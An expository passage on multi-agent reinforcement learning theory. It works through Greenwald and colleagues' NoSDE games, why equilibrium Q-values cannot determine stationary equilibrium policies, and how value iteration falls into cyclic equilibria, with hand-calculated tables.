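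Greenwald and Hall note that the oscillations of ordinary Q-learning in soccer get smaller only because the learning rate does. The falling learning rate could also explain the shrinking changes in their plots for correlated-Q in the grid games, where no theorem guarantees convergence. Dividing each change by the learning rate would be more informative, since it recovers the gap of 0.9 in the example, although random rewards and transitions would add noise. A direct test of equilibrium would fix the final policies and compute how much each player could gain by deviating.

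### Later tests

In 2005, Greenwald reported that value iteration with a known model ended up cycling through different policies in Grid Game 1 when it used the egalitarian rule. Egalitarian correlated-Q had earlier scored a perfect 100 for each player in that game, so good returns during play did not rule out instability in the underlying computation.

The same rule can cycle in Grid Game 2. Suppose that γ = 0.8 in the stage game above, that v and w are equal, and that the values of all later states have settled. If v is below 0.4, the egalitarian rule selects a fair coin toss to decide who moves in, which is worth 0.48 to each player, so the backup sets v to 0.48. A collision followed by another attempt is then worth 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.384, more than the 0.32 from moving up while the other player takes the middle. Moving in is now better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium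 is for both to move in and collide. This lowers v to 0.384, which is below 0.4, so the coin toss becomes an equilibrium again and the values of v and w alternate between 0.48 and 0.384 forever.

The players agree on the selection rule in this example, and there is no sampling noise. Noise could even help learning converge by pushing one player's value above 0.4 while the other's stayed below. The stage game would then have a single equilibrium, in which the player with the higher value moves in. That would fit the egalitarian variant's uneven score of 51 and 100.

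The most direct follow-up to Hu and Wellman's experiment is a 2020 test of delayed Nash Q-learning, which *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* introduces. The method starts with the highest possible Q-values and collects 50 samples for a joint action before each possible update. It then lowers the Q-value only if the reduction calculated from those samples is large enough. It reached a Nash equilibrium in all 50 runs of each grid game, after an average of 445,640 steps in Grid Game 1 and 485,460 in Grid Game 2.

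This is much better than 79 per cent, but the improvement is partly due to the design. Table entries never rise, and each successful update lowers one by at least a fixed amount, so the table must stop changing after finitely many updates in any game. The informative result is that the final strategies were equilibria in all 100 runs. The method's theoretical guarantee still depends on global optima or saddle points, and none of Grid Game 2's equilibria is either.

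Nash-Q also did badly in a game with only one state. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2014) used it as a baseline for a policy-search method. Nash-Q oscillated or ended at strategies that were not an equilibrium in 95 per cent of 100 runs, and Friend-Q did so in 40 per cent. The game has one deterministic and one mixed equilibrium. It is also "non-generic", meaning that its payoffs have coincidences, such as exact ties, that a tiny change would remove. Better estimates may not help in such a game, as in the one halfway between Harmony and Dilemma. Rawat's one-state games, where Nash-Q came close to equilibrium, are easier.

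Success rates also depend on the definition of success. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014), a large study of repeated matrix games, ordinary Q-learning's payoffs were consistent with a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game in 76.8 per cent of its runs, more than for any other algorithm in the study. This loose standard requires, in essence, that each player receive at least what it could guarantee itself. Mutual yielding in Chicken would therefore pass, although either driver could gain immediately by not yielding. In a true repeated-game equilibrium, the threat of later punishment would deter that deviation, but the algorithms in the study had no way to make such threats. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) also aims at repeated-game equilibria, and compares its algorithm with value iteration using correlated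 equilibria, among other methods, on a new set of grid games. Value iteration with correlated equilibria coordinates the players' actions, but it need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

### A clearer target in cooperative and opposed games

Bab and Brafman restricted their 2008 study to common-interest games and fixed-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In these classes a learner has a well-defined target. General-sum games may have many equilibria, none of them better for everyone, so it is unclear how to evaluate a learner that reaches one instead of another. Grid Game 2 has this problem, because changing the scores from 50 and 100 to 100 and 50 helps one player and hurts the other.

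Bab and Brafman criticised earlier experiments in common-interest and fixed-sum games for using small test models and a narrow selection of algorithms, and for lacking online learning. They compared Friend-Q, optimal adaptive learning and R-Max in common-interest games, and Foe-Q, R-Max and WoLF in fixed-sum games. WoLF changes its policy quickly when losing and cautiously when winning. They found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on the environment and the performance measure, and argued that convergence theorems do not indicate how well an algorithm will perform in practice.

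Two algorithms with the same limit can spread information through the table at very different speeds. Suppose all entries start at 0 and a team reaches a goal for the first time after four moves. Friend-Q changes only the entry for the last move, because the states reached by the earlier moves still had a value of 0. The reward takes at least three more passes along the path to reach the entry for the first move. One of Bab and Brafman's variants adds eligibility traces, which pass new information back to recently visited states, so all four entries can change on the first success. The traces speed up learning without changing which equilibrium the learner is looking for.

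### The missing hard case

All three grid games have deterministic equilibria, so a learner can succeed by finding the right action for each player in each state. Soccer requires randomisation, but it is zero-sum, and the minimax backup is a contraction. The 2003 experiments therefore never tested a general-sum game in which every stationary equilibrium requires randomisation. Greenwald and colleagues constructed such games two years later and used them to prove that the existing variants of value iteration fail to find stationary equilibrium policies in some general-sum Markov games.

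## Why the Q-values may not determine the equilibrium policy

Greenwald and colleagues constructed small games with two players, two states and deterministic transitions. In each state, only one player has a choice, with at most two actions. No deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium in these games, so they are called NoSDE games, for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". In a NoSDE game, a learner could have the exact Q-values of the equilibrium and still be unable to work out the equilibrium policy from them.

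### The keep-or-send game

In their example, player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2. Each can keep, which leaves the game in the same state, or send, which moves it to the other player's state. The discount factor is 3/4.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
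| 2 | Player 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A player who always keeps in its own state collects 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4. Sending gives the sender no immediate reward, so it is worthwhile only if the other player's behaviour then brings the sender enough reward.

There are four pairs of deterministic policies, and in each pair one player gains by changing.

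| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's value in state 1 | Player 2's value in state 2 | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Send | 0 | 5.14 | Player 1 gets 4 by keeping |
| Keep | Send | 4 | 0 | Player 2 gets 4 by keeping |
| Keep | Keep | 4 | 4 | Player 1 gets 9 by sending |
| Send | Keep | 9 | 4 | Player 2 gets 5.14 by sending |

If both players send, player 2 receives 3 on every other step, which is worth (3/4 × 3)/(1 − 9/16) = 36/7, or about 5.14, from state 2. Player 1 receives nothing and would rather keep. Once player 1 keeps, player 2 gets nothing by sending, so player 2 keeps too. Player 1 then prefers to send, because player 1 receives 3 per step while player 2 keeps. That is worth 12 from state 2 and 3/4 × 12 = 9 from state 1. But when player 1 sends, player 2 can collect the reward of 3 repeatedly by sending the game back, so both players send again, as in the first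 row.

### The stationary equilibrium

A stationary equilibrium always exists, and in this game's equilibrium both players must randomise. If either player used a deterministic policy, the other would have a single best reply, and the table shows that the first player would then want to change policy.

Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 send, respectively. As in Chicken, each player's indifference determines the other's probability.

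Player 1 can get 4 in state 1 by always keeping, so sending must also be worth 4. Sending pays 0 and leads to state 2, so 3/4 × V₁(2) = 4, which gives V₁(2) = 16/3. Player 2's choice in state 2 must produce this value. If player 2 sends, player 1 gets 0 + 3/4 × 4 = 3, and if player 2 keeps, player 1 gets 3 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 7. Therefore

3q + 7(1 − q) = 16/3, so q = 5/12

The same reasoning applies to player 2. Keeping is worth 4 in state 2, so V₂(1) must be 16/3. If player 1 sends, player 2 gets 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 6, and if player 1 keeps, player 2 gets 0 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 4. Therefore

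6p + 4(1 − p) = 16/3, so p = 2/3

In the game's only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Greenwald and colleagues prove that every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium. It is both a Nash and a correlated equilibrium because only one player moves at a time, so a mediator has nothing to coordinate.

In the keep-or-send game, player 1 randomises to stop player 2 from deviating, rather than to be unpredictable as in rock, paper, scissors. Neither player has anything to hide, because each sees the state and the other's last move before choosing. Player 1 gets the same value from any p as long as player 2 sticks to 5/12. It has to choose 2/3 only because any other probability would give player 2 a reason to deviate. Zero-sum turn-taking games never require this kind of randomisation.

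Greenwald and colleagues later presented another example, in which either player can end the game. Players A and B take turns to quit or send. If A quits, A gets 1 and B loses 2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B loses 1. Sending pays nothing and passes the choice to the other player. A would like B to quit, while B would like the game to go on forever, although B would rather quit than wait for A to do so. When γ is above 1/2, the four deterministic pairs again lead into one another:

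- If both quit, A prefers to send, because 2γ is more than 1.
- If A sends and B quits, B prefers to send, because 0 is more than −1.
- If both send, A prefers to quit, because 1 is more than 0.
- If A quits and B sends, B prefers to quit, because −1 is more than −2γ.

With γ = 3/4, indifference requires each player to send with probability 8/15. With γ at 1/2 or below, there is a deterministic equilibrium in which A quits and B sends. Whether equilibrium in such a game requires randomisation can therefore depend on how much the players value the future.

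### What the equilibrium Q-values leave out

In the keep-or-send game, player 1's equilibrium values are 4 in state 1 and 16/3 in state 2, and player 2's are 16/3 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. They give the following Q-values.

| State and action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1 + 3/4 × 4 = 4 | 0 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 |
| State 1, send | 0 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 | 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 6 |
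| State 2, keep | 3 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 7 | 1 + 3/4 × 4 = 4 |
| State 2, send | 0 + 3/4 × 4 = 3 | 0 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 |

Only player 1 chooses in state 1 and only player 2 in state 2, and both actions, keep and send, are worth 4 to the player choosing. Every mixture of keep and send is therefore an equilibrium of the stage game in each state. The equilibrium policy of the Markov game uses one of these mixtures in each state, but we cannot tell which one from the stage games.

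The selection rules do not help. Albrecht and colleagues point out that when only one player has a choice, every equilibrium concept reduces to picking an action with the highest Q-value for that player. A learner that breaks ties by picking one action ends up with one of the four deterministic pairs, none of which is an equilibrium. The utilitarian rule breaks ties by total payoff, so it picks send in state 1, where the total is 10 compared with 8 for keep, and keep in state 2, where the total is 11 compared with 7 for send. Player 2 would then gain by sending. Choosing keep in state 2 also raises player 1's value there from 16/3 to 7, so the next backup moves the table away from the equilibrium Q-values.

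A learner could instead split ties evenly. If both players send with probability 1/2, each has a value of 3.5 in its own state, but either could get 4 by always keeping.

### A second game with the same Q-values

Theorem 1 of *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* shows that for every NoSDE game there is another NoSDE game that differs only in its rewards and has the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy and different state values. So no general rule can recover the equilibrium probabilities, here 2/3 and 5/12, from the Q-values in the table alone.

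They do not give an example of such a second game. The one below illustrates the theorem and is easy to check. It adds 0.25 to four of the eight rewards in the keep-or-send game and leaves the rest unchanged.

| | Original game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's reward when player 1 sends in state 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Player 1's reward when player 2 keeps in state 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Player 2's reward when player 1 keeps in state 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
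| Player 2's reward when player 2 sends in state 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Player 1's equilibrium value in state 2 | 16/3 | 5 |
| Player 2's equilibrium value in state 1 | 16/3 | 5 |
| Probability that player 1 sends | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability that player 2 sends | 5/12 | 1/2 |

As before, always keeping is worth 4 to player 1 in state 1. Sending is also worth 4 only if 0.25 + 3/4 × V₁(2) = 4, so V₁(2) must be 5. In state 2, player 1 gets 0 + 3/4 × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends and 3.25 + 3/4 × 5 = 7 if player 2 keeps. These average to 5 only if player 2 sends with probability 1/2. For player 2, V₂(1) must also be 5. In state 1, player 2 gets 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 6 if player 1 sends and 0.25 + 3/4 × 5 = 4 if player 1 keeps, so player 1 must also send with probability 1/2.

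The Q-values are 4 and 4, 7 and 3, 4 and 6, and 4 and 4, the same as in the original game. Each of the four higher rewards comes just before a state whose value to that player is lower by 1/3. Discounting reduces this difference to 0.25, which cancels the increase in reward.

The second game has no deterministic stationary equilibrium either. If both players send, player 1 can raise its value in state 1 from about 0.57 to 4 by keeping. If player 1 keeps and player 2 sends, player 2 can raise its value from 1 to 4 by keeping. If both keep, player 1 can raise its value from 4 to 10 by sending. If player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, player 2 can raise its value from 4 to about 5.71 by sending.

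A rule that derives a policy from the Q-values must give the same answer in both games, so it is wrong in at least one. For example, splitting ties evenly is correct only in the second game, while a rule designed to output 2/3 and 5/12 would be correct only in the original.

There are infinitely many such games. Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, note that the rewards of the keep-or-send game can vary within an interval without affecting the Q-values, although the equilibrium policy changes. The interval is easy to calculate. Choose any p and q strictly between 0 and 1, and set

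- player 1's reward for sending in state 1 to 3q − 1.25
- player 1's reward when player 2 keeps in state 2 to 3q + 1.75
- player 2's rewards when player 1 keeps in state 1 and when player 2 sends in state 2 to 1 − 1.5p

The other four rewards stay the same. Every choice gives a NoSDE game with the Q-values above, in which player 1 sends with probability p and player 2 sends with probability q. Within this family, the Q-values therefore contain no information about the two probabilities.

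A wrong guess can also lower a player's value. If q is 0.9, player 1's two adjusted rewards are 1.45 and 4.45. When both players split the tie evenly, player 1 has a value of 6.4 in state 1, but it could get about 7.49 by always sending.

### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 concerns the last step of learning, in which the learner derives a policy from its table of Q-values. The theorem applies even when every entry is exactly right, so better exploration, more data or a smaller learning rate would not help. Whether value iteration reaches the equilibrium Q-values is a separate difficulty. Garrido-Merchán summarises the result by saying that the stationary equilibrium policy "is not a function of the Q-values".

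The theorem does not apply to zero-sum games, where the Q-values are enough to find an equilibrium policy, as in minimax-Q. It does not imply that NoSDE games are hard to solve, since a few lines of algebra solve the keep-or-send game. It also does not cover learners that keep other information in addition to the Q-values.

The two games above have the same transitions and discount factor, so knowing these is not enough to tell the games apart. A learner that keeps a model of the game can tell them apart because it also knows the rewards. Sending from state 1 leads to state 2, so player 1's value in state 2 is (4 − 0)/0.75 = 16/3 in the original game and (4 − 0.25)/0.75 = 5 in the second. Ordinary Q-learning discards each observed reward after using it to update a Q-value.

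Theorem 1 is sometimes described too broadly. *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (Pérolat, Strub and colleagues, 2016) cites it as showing that no algorithm based on Q-values or state values can find a stationary Nash equilibrium in general-sum games. But the theorem states that the two games have different state values, so it gives no reason to think state values are insufficient.

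A small but not negligible share of random games need randomisation in this way. Greenwald and colleagues generated turn-taking games with random rewards, deterministic transitions, two to five states, and two to ten actions for the player who moves. Up to 5 per cent of them had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Most of these games are larger than a NoSDE game, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but a learner that always picks the same action in a given state cannot reach their equilibria either.

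### Recovering the policy from the state values

In a footnote, Greenwald and colleagues suggest that storing state values alongside the Q-values might avoid the problem. They knew of no algorithm that did this and did not pursue the idea.

In the keep-or-send game, the learner can recover player 2's policy in state 2 if it stores player 1's value for that state along with the Q-values. Player 1's Q-values there are 3 if player 2 sends and 7 if player 2 keeps. If the stored value is 16/3, player 2 must send with probability 5/12, since no other mixture has that average. If the stored value is 5, the probability must be 1/2.

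Hansen and Nie show that this method works in every two-player turn-taking game. Suppose someone supplies the state values of a stationary Nash equilibrium but not its policy. The policy can be computed in three steps:

1. For each action in each state, add the immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state. This gives both players' Q-values.
2. In each state, find the actions that are best for the player who chooses there, and give every other action probability 0.
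3. Choose probabilities for the remaining actions that add up to 1 and give the other player an average Q-value equal to its state value.

The third step is to solve a set of linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming can do in polynomial time. The equations are linear because the Q-values are already known, so each unknown probability is multiplied by a fixed number. If the state values were unknown, the equations would contain products of unknowns and would not be linear.

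Any solution is an equilibrium, because the policy reproduces the supplied values and uses only the best actions in every stage game.

State values alone are still not enough, because the first step needs the rewards and transition probabilities. A learner without a model would have to store both the state values and the Q-values. It would also have to learn the values of an equilibrium, which is the hard part.

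With two players, if the player who chooses is indifferent among several actions, it can mix them to produce any value for the other player between the other player's lowest and highest Q-values for those actions. In state 2 of the keep-or-send game, the range for player 1 is 3 to 7. Hansen and Nie use this property to search for equilibrium values without keeping track of probabilities. With three players, the same mixture has to produce the correct values for both of the other players, and a pair of values may be unattainable even if each lies within its own range.

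When several players move simultaneously, the third step remains linear for correlated equilibria but not for Nash equilibria. To find a correlated equilibrium, the learner can solve the obedience conditions in each state together with the requirement that each player's average Q-value equal that player's value for the state.

The method is sensitive to small errors. If the learner stores 5.3 instead of 16/3 as player 1's value in state 2, then in state 1 sending appears to be worth 3.975, while keeping is worth 4. Keeping is then the only best action, so the second step sets the probability of sending to 0. Player 2's average Q-value in state 1 would then be about 4, not 16/3, and the equations have no solution. A practical version has to treat nearly equal Q-values as tied.

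Pérolat and colleagues allow for approximation by searching for a policy and state values together. They minimise the sum of two errors: how far the values are from those the policy produces, and how far they are from what each player could get by a best response to the others' policies. If both errors are zero, the policy is a Nash equilibrium, and if both are small, it is close to one on average over players and states. In the keep-or-send game, the policy with probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 has zero error when paired with the correct state values. Splitting ties evenly gives player 1 an average of 5 in state 2 instead of 16/3, so the error reveals a mistake that the equilibrium Q-values alone would not.

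### Learning the probabilities separately

Kash and colleagues tested a different remedy on the keep-or-send game. Their learner stores action probabilities for each state and adjusts them with a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that the average reward approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. The algorithm uses the Q-values as rewards, and each player's backup uses the other's current policy.

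With all six no-regret algorithms tested, the average of the Q-values over time approached the equilibrium Q-values, and player 1's average probability of sending settled down. But it settled at the equilibrium probability of 2/3 with only two of the six, so correct average Q-values did not guarantee the correct average policy.

This can happen because the policies and Q-values keep cycling under those four algorithms. If player 1 sends more often when sending is unusually good for player 2, then player 2's average value in state 1 is higher than the value calculated from its average Q-values and player 1's average probability of sending. The average Q-values can therefore match the equilibrium Q-values even though the average policy differs from the equilibrium policy.

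Under the two successful algorithms, the policy itself stopped changing. One is a version of regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in the past, modified to ignore negative regrets. The other is an "optimistic" algorithm that counts the latest reward more than once. In the standard theory, it is counted twice, but in this game the policy settled only when it was counted three or more times. Kash and colleagues' convergence proof covers single-agent problems and some limited extensions, so the success in the keep-or-send game has been shown only by experiment.

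### Friend and foe values

Friend-or-foe Q-learning converges in the keep-or-send game to Q-values that do not tie. But these are not the equilibrium Q-values, and they lead to deterministic policies.

If player 1 treats player 2 as a friend, it assumes that player 2 will keep in state 2, giving it 3 on every step. State 2 is then worth 12 to player 1, and sending from state 1 is worth 9. Keeping once before sending is worth only 1 + 3/4 × 9 = 7.75, so player 1 sends. If player 2 treats player 1 as a friend, it assumes that player 1 will always send in state 1. Sending from state 2 is then worth 36/7, or about 5.14, compared with about 4.86 for keeping once before sending, so player 2 sends too. Player 2's expectation is correct, but player 1 gets 0 instead of the 9 it expects. Player 1 would get 4 by keeping.

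If both players use foe values, both keep. Player 1 assumes that player 2 will send whenever the game reaches state 2, because that is the worst player 2 can do to it. State 2 is then worth 3/4 × 4 = 3 to player 1, and sending from state 1 is worth 2.25, less than the 4 it gets by keeping. Player 2 assumes that player 1 will always keep in state 1, which gives player 2 nothing, so sending is worth 0 and keeping is worth 4. Both receive the 4 they expect in their own states, but player 1 could get 9 by sending.

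Mixed labels don't produce an equilibrium either. They happened to in Chicken, but here a friend always sends and a foe always keeps, so the four combinations of labels lead to the four deterministic pairs. The second game has the same outcomes. Greenwald and colleagues state that in NoSDE games generally, value iteration with friend or foe values converges to deterministic policies that are not equilibria.

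## How value iteration falls into cycles

Theorem 1 concerns a learner that already has the equilibrium Q-values. In the keep-or-send game, value iteration does not reach those values. Starting from zero, it cycles through the same five choices forever, even with an exact model and no sampling noise.

### Five policies that repeat

Each sweep updates the values of both states once. For player 1, keeping is worth 1 + 3/4 × V₁(1) and sending is worth 3/4 × V₁(2), so player 1 sends when V₁(2) exceeds V₁(1) by more than 4/3. Player 2 sends when V₂(1) exceeds V₂(2) by more than 4/3. Greenwald and colleagues do not give the resulting values, but the simple rewards make them easy to calculate by hand.

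| Sweep | Player 1, player 2 | V₁(1) | V₁(2) | V₂(1) | V₂(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep, keep | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Send, keep | 2.25 | 5.25 | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 | Send, send | 3.94 | 1.69 | 4.31 | 2.81 |
| 4 | Keep, send | 3.95 | 2.95 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| 5 | Keep, keep | 3.96 | 5.21 | 2.43 | 3.43 |
| 6 | Keep, keep | 3.97 | 6.91 | 1.82 | 3.57 |
| 7 | Send, keep | 5.18 | 8.18 | 5.68 | 3.68 |

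From sweep 3 to sweep 6, player 1's value in state 1 rises gradually towards 4, its value at the stationary equilibrium. On sweep 7 it jumps to 5.18 because player 1 switches to sending.

From then on, the same five pairs of choices repeat, and the values approach a fixed cycle. Every five sweeps, their distance from that cycle is multiplied by γ⁵, or about 0.24. The table gives the limiting values, also calculated by hand, and the two gaps that determine the next choices.

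| Choices | V₁(1) | V₁(2) | V₂(1) | V₂(2) | V₁(2) − V₁(1) | V₂(1) − V₂(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep | 5.19 | 8.13 | 2.62 | 4.37 | 2.94 | −1.75 |
| Send, keep | 6.10 | 9.10 | 6.28 | 4.28 | 3 | 2 |
| Send, send | 6.82 | 4.57 | 6.21 | 4.71 | −2.25 | 1.5 |
| Keep, send | 6.12 | 5.12 | 4.66 | 4.66 | −1 | 0 |
| Keep, keep | 5.59 | 6.84 | 3.49 | 4.49 | 1.25 | −1 |
| Stationary equilibrium | 4 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

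Player 1's value in state 1 never falls below 5.19, so the rotation does not even circle around the equilibrium value of 4.

### Why each switch is later reversed

While both players keep, state 2 becomes steadily more valuable to player 1, who collects 3 per step there. Once player 1's gap passes 4/3, player 1 sends. This raises player 2's value in state 1 from 2.62 to 6.28 in a single sweep, because player 2 receives 3 whenever player 1 sends. Player 2 now gains by moving the game to state 1, so it sends too. Player 1's value in state 2 then drops from 9.10 to 4.57, so player 1 goes back to keeping. This lowers player 2's value in state 1, and player 2 also goes back to keeping. The next sweep leaves player 1's gap at 1.25, just short of 4/3, so both players keep for a second time before the cycle repeats.

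When one player switches, the other player's value jumps, as it did between Harmony and Dilemma. The values could settle on one side of the tie in that case, but here the jump pushes the other player across a tie of its own, and that player's switch undoes the first.

The starting values make no difference to the outcome. After a sweep in which player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, the gaps are exactly 3 and 2 whatever the values were before. Player 1's new values are 3/4 × V₁(2) and 3 + 3/4 × V₁(2), so the old value cancels from their difference, and the same happens for player 2. Every later gap in the table follows from these two. It remains to check that "send, keep" always comes up:

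- After "keep, send" the gaps are −1 and 0, so both players keep.
- While both keep, player 1's gap climbs towards 8 and player 2's falls towards −4. Eventually player 1 sends while player 2 still keeps.
- After "send, send", player 1's gap is negative, so player 1 keeps on the next sweep, which leads to one of the first two cases.

So value iteration enters this rotation from any starting table, provided the rule picks a single action when that table contains a tie.

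### What Greenwald and colleagues proved

Theorems 2 and 3 of *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* apply to all NoSDE games and all starting values under the utilitarian rule. By Theorem 2, after some finite number of sweeps, the most recent policies form an exact cyclic equilibrium, a repeating sequence of policies in which no player gains by deviating at any stage. By Theorem 3, the state values do not converge to those of the game's one stationary equilibrium. The other correlated-equilibrium rules do not avoid this problem, because in a turn-taking game the utilitarian rule is a valid implementation of each of them.

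Theorem 4 shows that in the keep-or-send game, values that start at zero do not converge to those of the stationary equilibrium under any rule that selects equilibria of the stage games, whether or not the rule is utilitarian. In the tables above, neither gap ever equals 4/3, so the player who chooses never faces a tie, and each stage game has only one equilibrium to select. The restriction to a start from zero is necessary, because a rule that broke ties with probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 would stay at the stationary equilibrium if it started there.

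Theorem 3 implies that the state values cannot converge at all in a NoSDE game. Suppose they did. The Q-values, which are computed from them, would converge too. The selected policies might keep changing, but a subsequence of them would converge to some policy, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Each selected policy satisfies the equilibrium inequalities of its stage games, and these inequalities are weak, so they still hold in the limit. The limiting policy would therefore be an equilibrium of the limiting stage games, and its payoffs there would be the limiting values. That would make it a stationary equilibrium of the Markov game. A NoSDE game has only one stationary equilibrium, and Theorem 3 rules out its values as the limit.

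Most of this argument applies to every Markov game. If the values in value iteration with Nash or correlated equilibria converge, they converge to those of a stationary equilibrium. Friend and foe backups can converge to the wrong values because they do not select equilibria of the stage games.

In practice a program stops after finitely many sweeps, and Greenwald and colleagues give two error bounds for that case. They state that if the final values for all players and states are within ε of those one sweep earlier, no player can gain more than εγ/(1 − γ) by deviating from the final policy. If the final values are instead within ε of those k sweeps earlier, their bound for the cycle of k policies is εγ/(1 − γᵏ).

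These constants bound the error in a single Q-value. The gain from a deviation is the difference between two Q-values, whose errors can have opposite signs, so it can be up to twice as large. Suppose one decision-maker chooses between a state that gives a reward of ε on every step and one that gives −ε. After one sweep from zero, no value has changed by more than ε, and the two choices still have equal Q-values. With γ = 3/4, choosing the wrong state reduces the return by 6ε, whereas the printed bound is 3ε. Doubling the bounds does not change how they behave as ε shrinks.

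Because all the values lie in a bounded range, two sweeps must eventually produce nearly equal values, so value iteration always yields an approximate cyclic equilibrium. The bounds don't determine how many sweeps this takes or how long the cycle will be.

### Cyclic equilibria

A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary policies π₁, …, πₖ that the players use in turn, returning to π₁ after πₖ. The reward-to-go at each stage depends on what the players will do at the next one, so every stage has its own Q-values:

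Qᵢʲ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢʲ⁺¹(s′), where stage k + 1 means stage 1

The cyclic policy is a cyclic equilibrium if, at every stage j and in every state, πⱼ is an equilibrium of the stage game with payoffs Qʲ. A stationary equilibrium is the special case k = 1. A cyclic policy rotates in a fixed order regardless of what anyone did earlier, unlike tit-for-tat, which answers a defection with a defection.

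The players have to go through the policies in the reverse of the order in which value iteration found them. Each sweep computes the best choices on the assumption that the previous sweep's values come next. The newest policy must therefore come first in play, followed by the one before it. For the keep-or-send game, the order of play is:

1. keep, keep
2. keep, keep
3. keep, send
4. send, send
5. send, keep

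The original order is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would send just before a stage at which player 2 sends the game straight back. By hand calculation, player 1's value in state 1 at the "send, keep" stage would be about 1.71 if it sends, and 2.14 if it keeps.

In the correct order, play settles into a loop of five steps. Player 1 sends, which pays player 2 a reward of 3. Player 2 then keeps three times, each time paying player 1 a reward of 3 and itself a reward of 1, before sending the game back. Player 1 averages 1.8 per step and player 2 averages 1.2, whereas a player who always keeps in its own state gets 1. Each player sends because, at that step of the cycle, the other is about to take an action that pays it 3. A player starting in its own state does better at every stage of the cycle than at the stationary equilibrium.

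The players in a cyclic equilibrium need a shared clock, because they can see the state and each other's moves but can't work out the current stage from either. Greenwald and colleagues imagine a referee who knows the stage and, in the correlated version, also gives each player its instruction. If player 1's clock ran one step late, player 1 would keep once before sending, and the averages would fall to 1.4 and 1.0.

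Game theorists knew of such equilibria before reinforcement learning researchers studied them. In *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997), Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze describe a three-player game that has only cyclic equilibria and lacks even approximate stationary ones. This does not contradict Fink and Takahashi's existence theorem, because the theorem applies to discounted rewards and the players in this game care about their long-run average reward.

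Value iteration started from zero is also backward induction for a game with a fixed number of steps. In a single-agent problem, the effect of the last step fades as the number of steps grows, and the best first action eventually stops changing. In the keep-or-send game this effect never fades, so player 1 keeps with 1,001 steps left but sends with 1,002.

The procedure that produces the five-policy cycle is dynamic programming, and in NoSDE games it finds an exact non-stationary equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán concludes from Theorem 1 and a hardness result for stationary equilibria that dynamic programming has no counterpart in general-sum sequential games, and that online learning is the way to reach non-stationary targets. This conclusion is fair only as a statement about stationary policies.

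### Longer cycles for more patient players

The quit-or-send game has a cyclic equilibrium of four policies when γ is 2/3. In slides from 2006, Greenwald and colleagues list the policies in order of play, with their values to A and B in each player's state.

| Stage | A | B | Values in A's state | Values in B's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quits | Sends | 1, −2 | 8/9, −4/9 |
| 2 | Sends | Sends | 4/3, −2/3 | 8/9, −4/9 |
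| 3 | Sends | Quits | 4/3, −2/3 | 2, −1 |
| 4 | Quits | Quits | 1, −2 | 2, −1 |

Each choice can be checked against the next row. At stage 2, A expects B to quit at stage 3, so sending is worth 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 to A, more than the 1 from quitting. At stage 1, A expects B to send at stage 2, so sending is worth only 2/3 × 8/9, or about 0.59, and A quits. B sends at stage 1 because A will send at stage 2, which makes sending worth −4/9 to B, compared with −1 from quitting. At stage 3, B expects A to quit next, which would give B −4/3, so B quits first and gets −1.

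The cycle gets longer as the players become more patient. The slides show 8 policies at γ = 0.9 and 693,149 at γ = 0.999999, and both players send in nearly all of them. A keeps passing the game back and forth as long as the discounted prize of 2, which it gets when B finally quits, is worth more than 1 now. B's turns are an odd number of moves away from A's, so if m is the smallest odd number for which 2γᵐ is below 1, the cycle has m + 1 policies. This gives 4 for γ = 2/3 and 8 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.999999 it gives 693,148, one fewer than on the slide, though the extra policy reduces A's payoff by less than a millionth.

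The usual stopping test also fails on a cycle this long. During the long phase, no value changes by more than about four millionths per sweep, so a program with a tolerance of 0.0001 would report convergence and return "both send". A would then get 0 forever, when it could quit and get 1. The first error bound allows for this, because dividing four millionths by 1 − γ (one millionth) gives a permitted gain of about 4, which is more than is at stake in the game.

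### Random games

Greenwald and colleagues tested how often value iteration cycles by running it on randomly generated two-player games. Rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 99, each joint action led to one randomly chosen next state, and γ was 0.75. They ran 1,000 sweeps per game. They counted a run as converged to a stationary policy if the last two sets of values differed by at most 0.0001, and as converged to a cycle if the values repeated, within the same tolerance, over an entire cycle of at most 100 sweeps.

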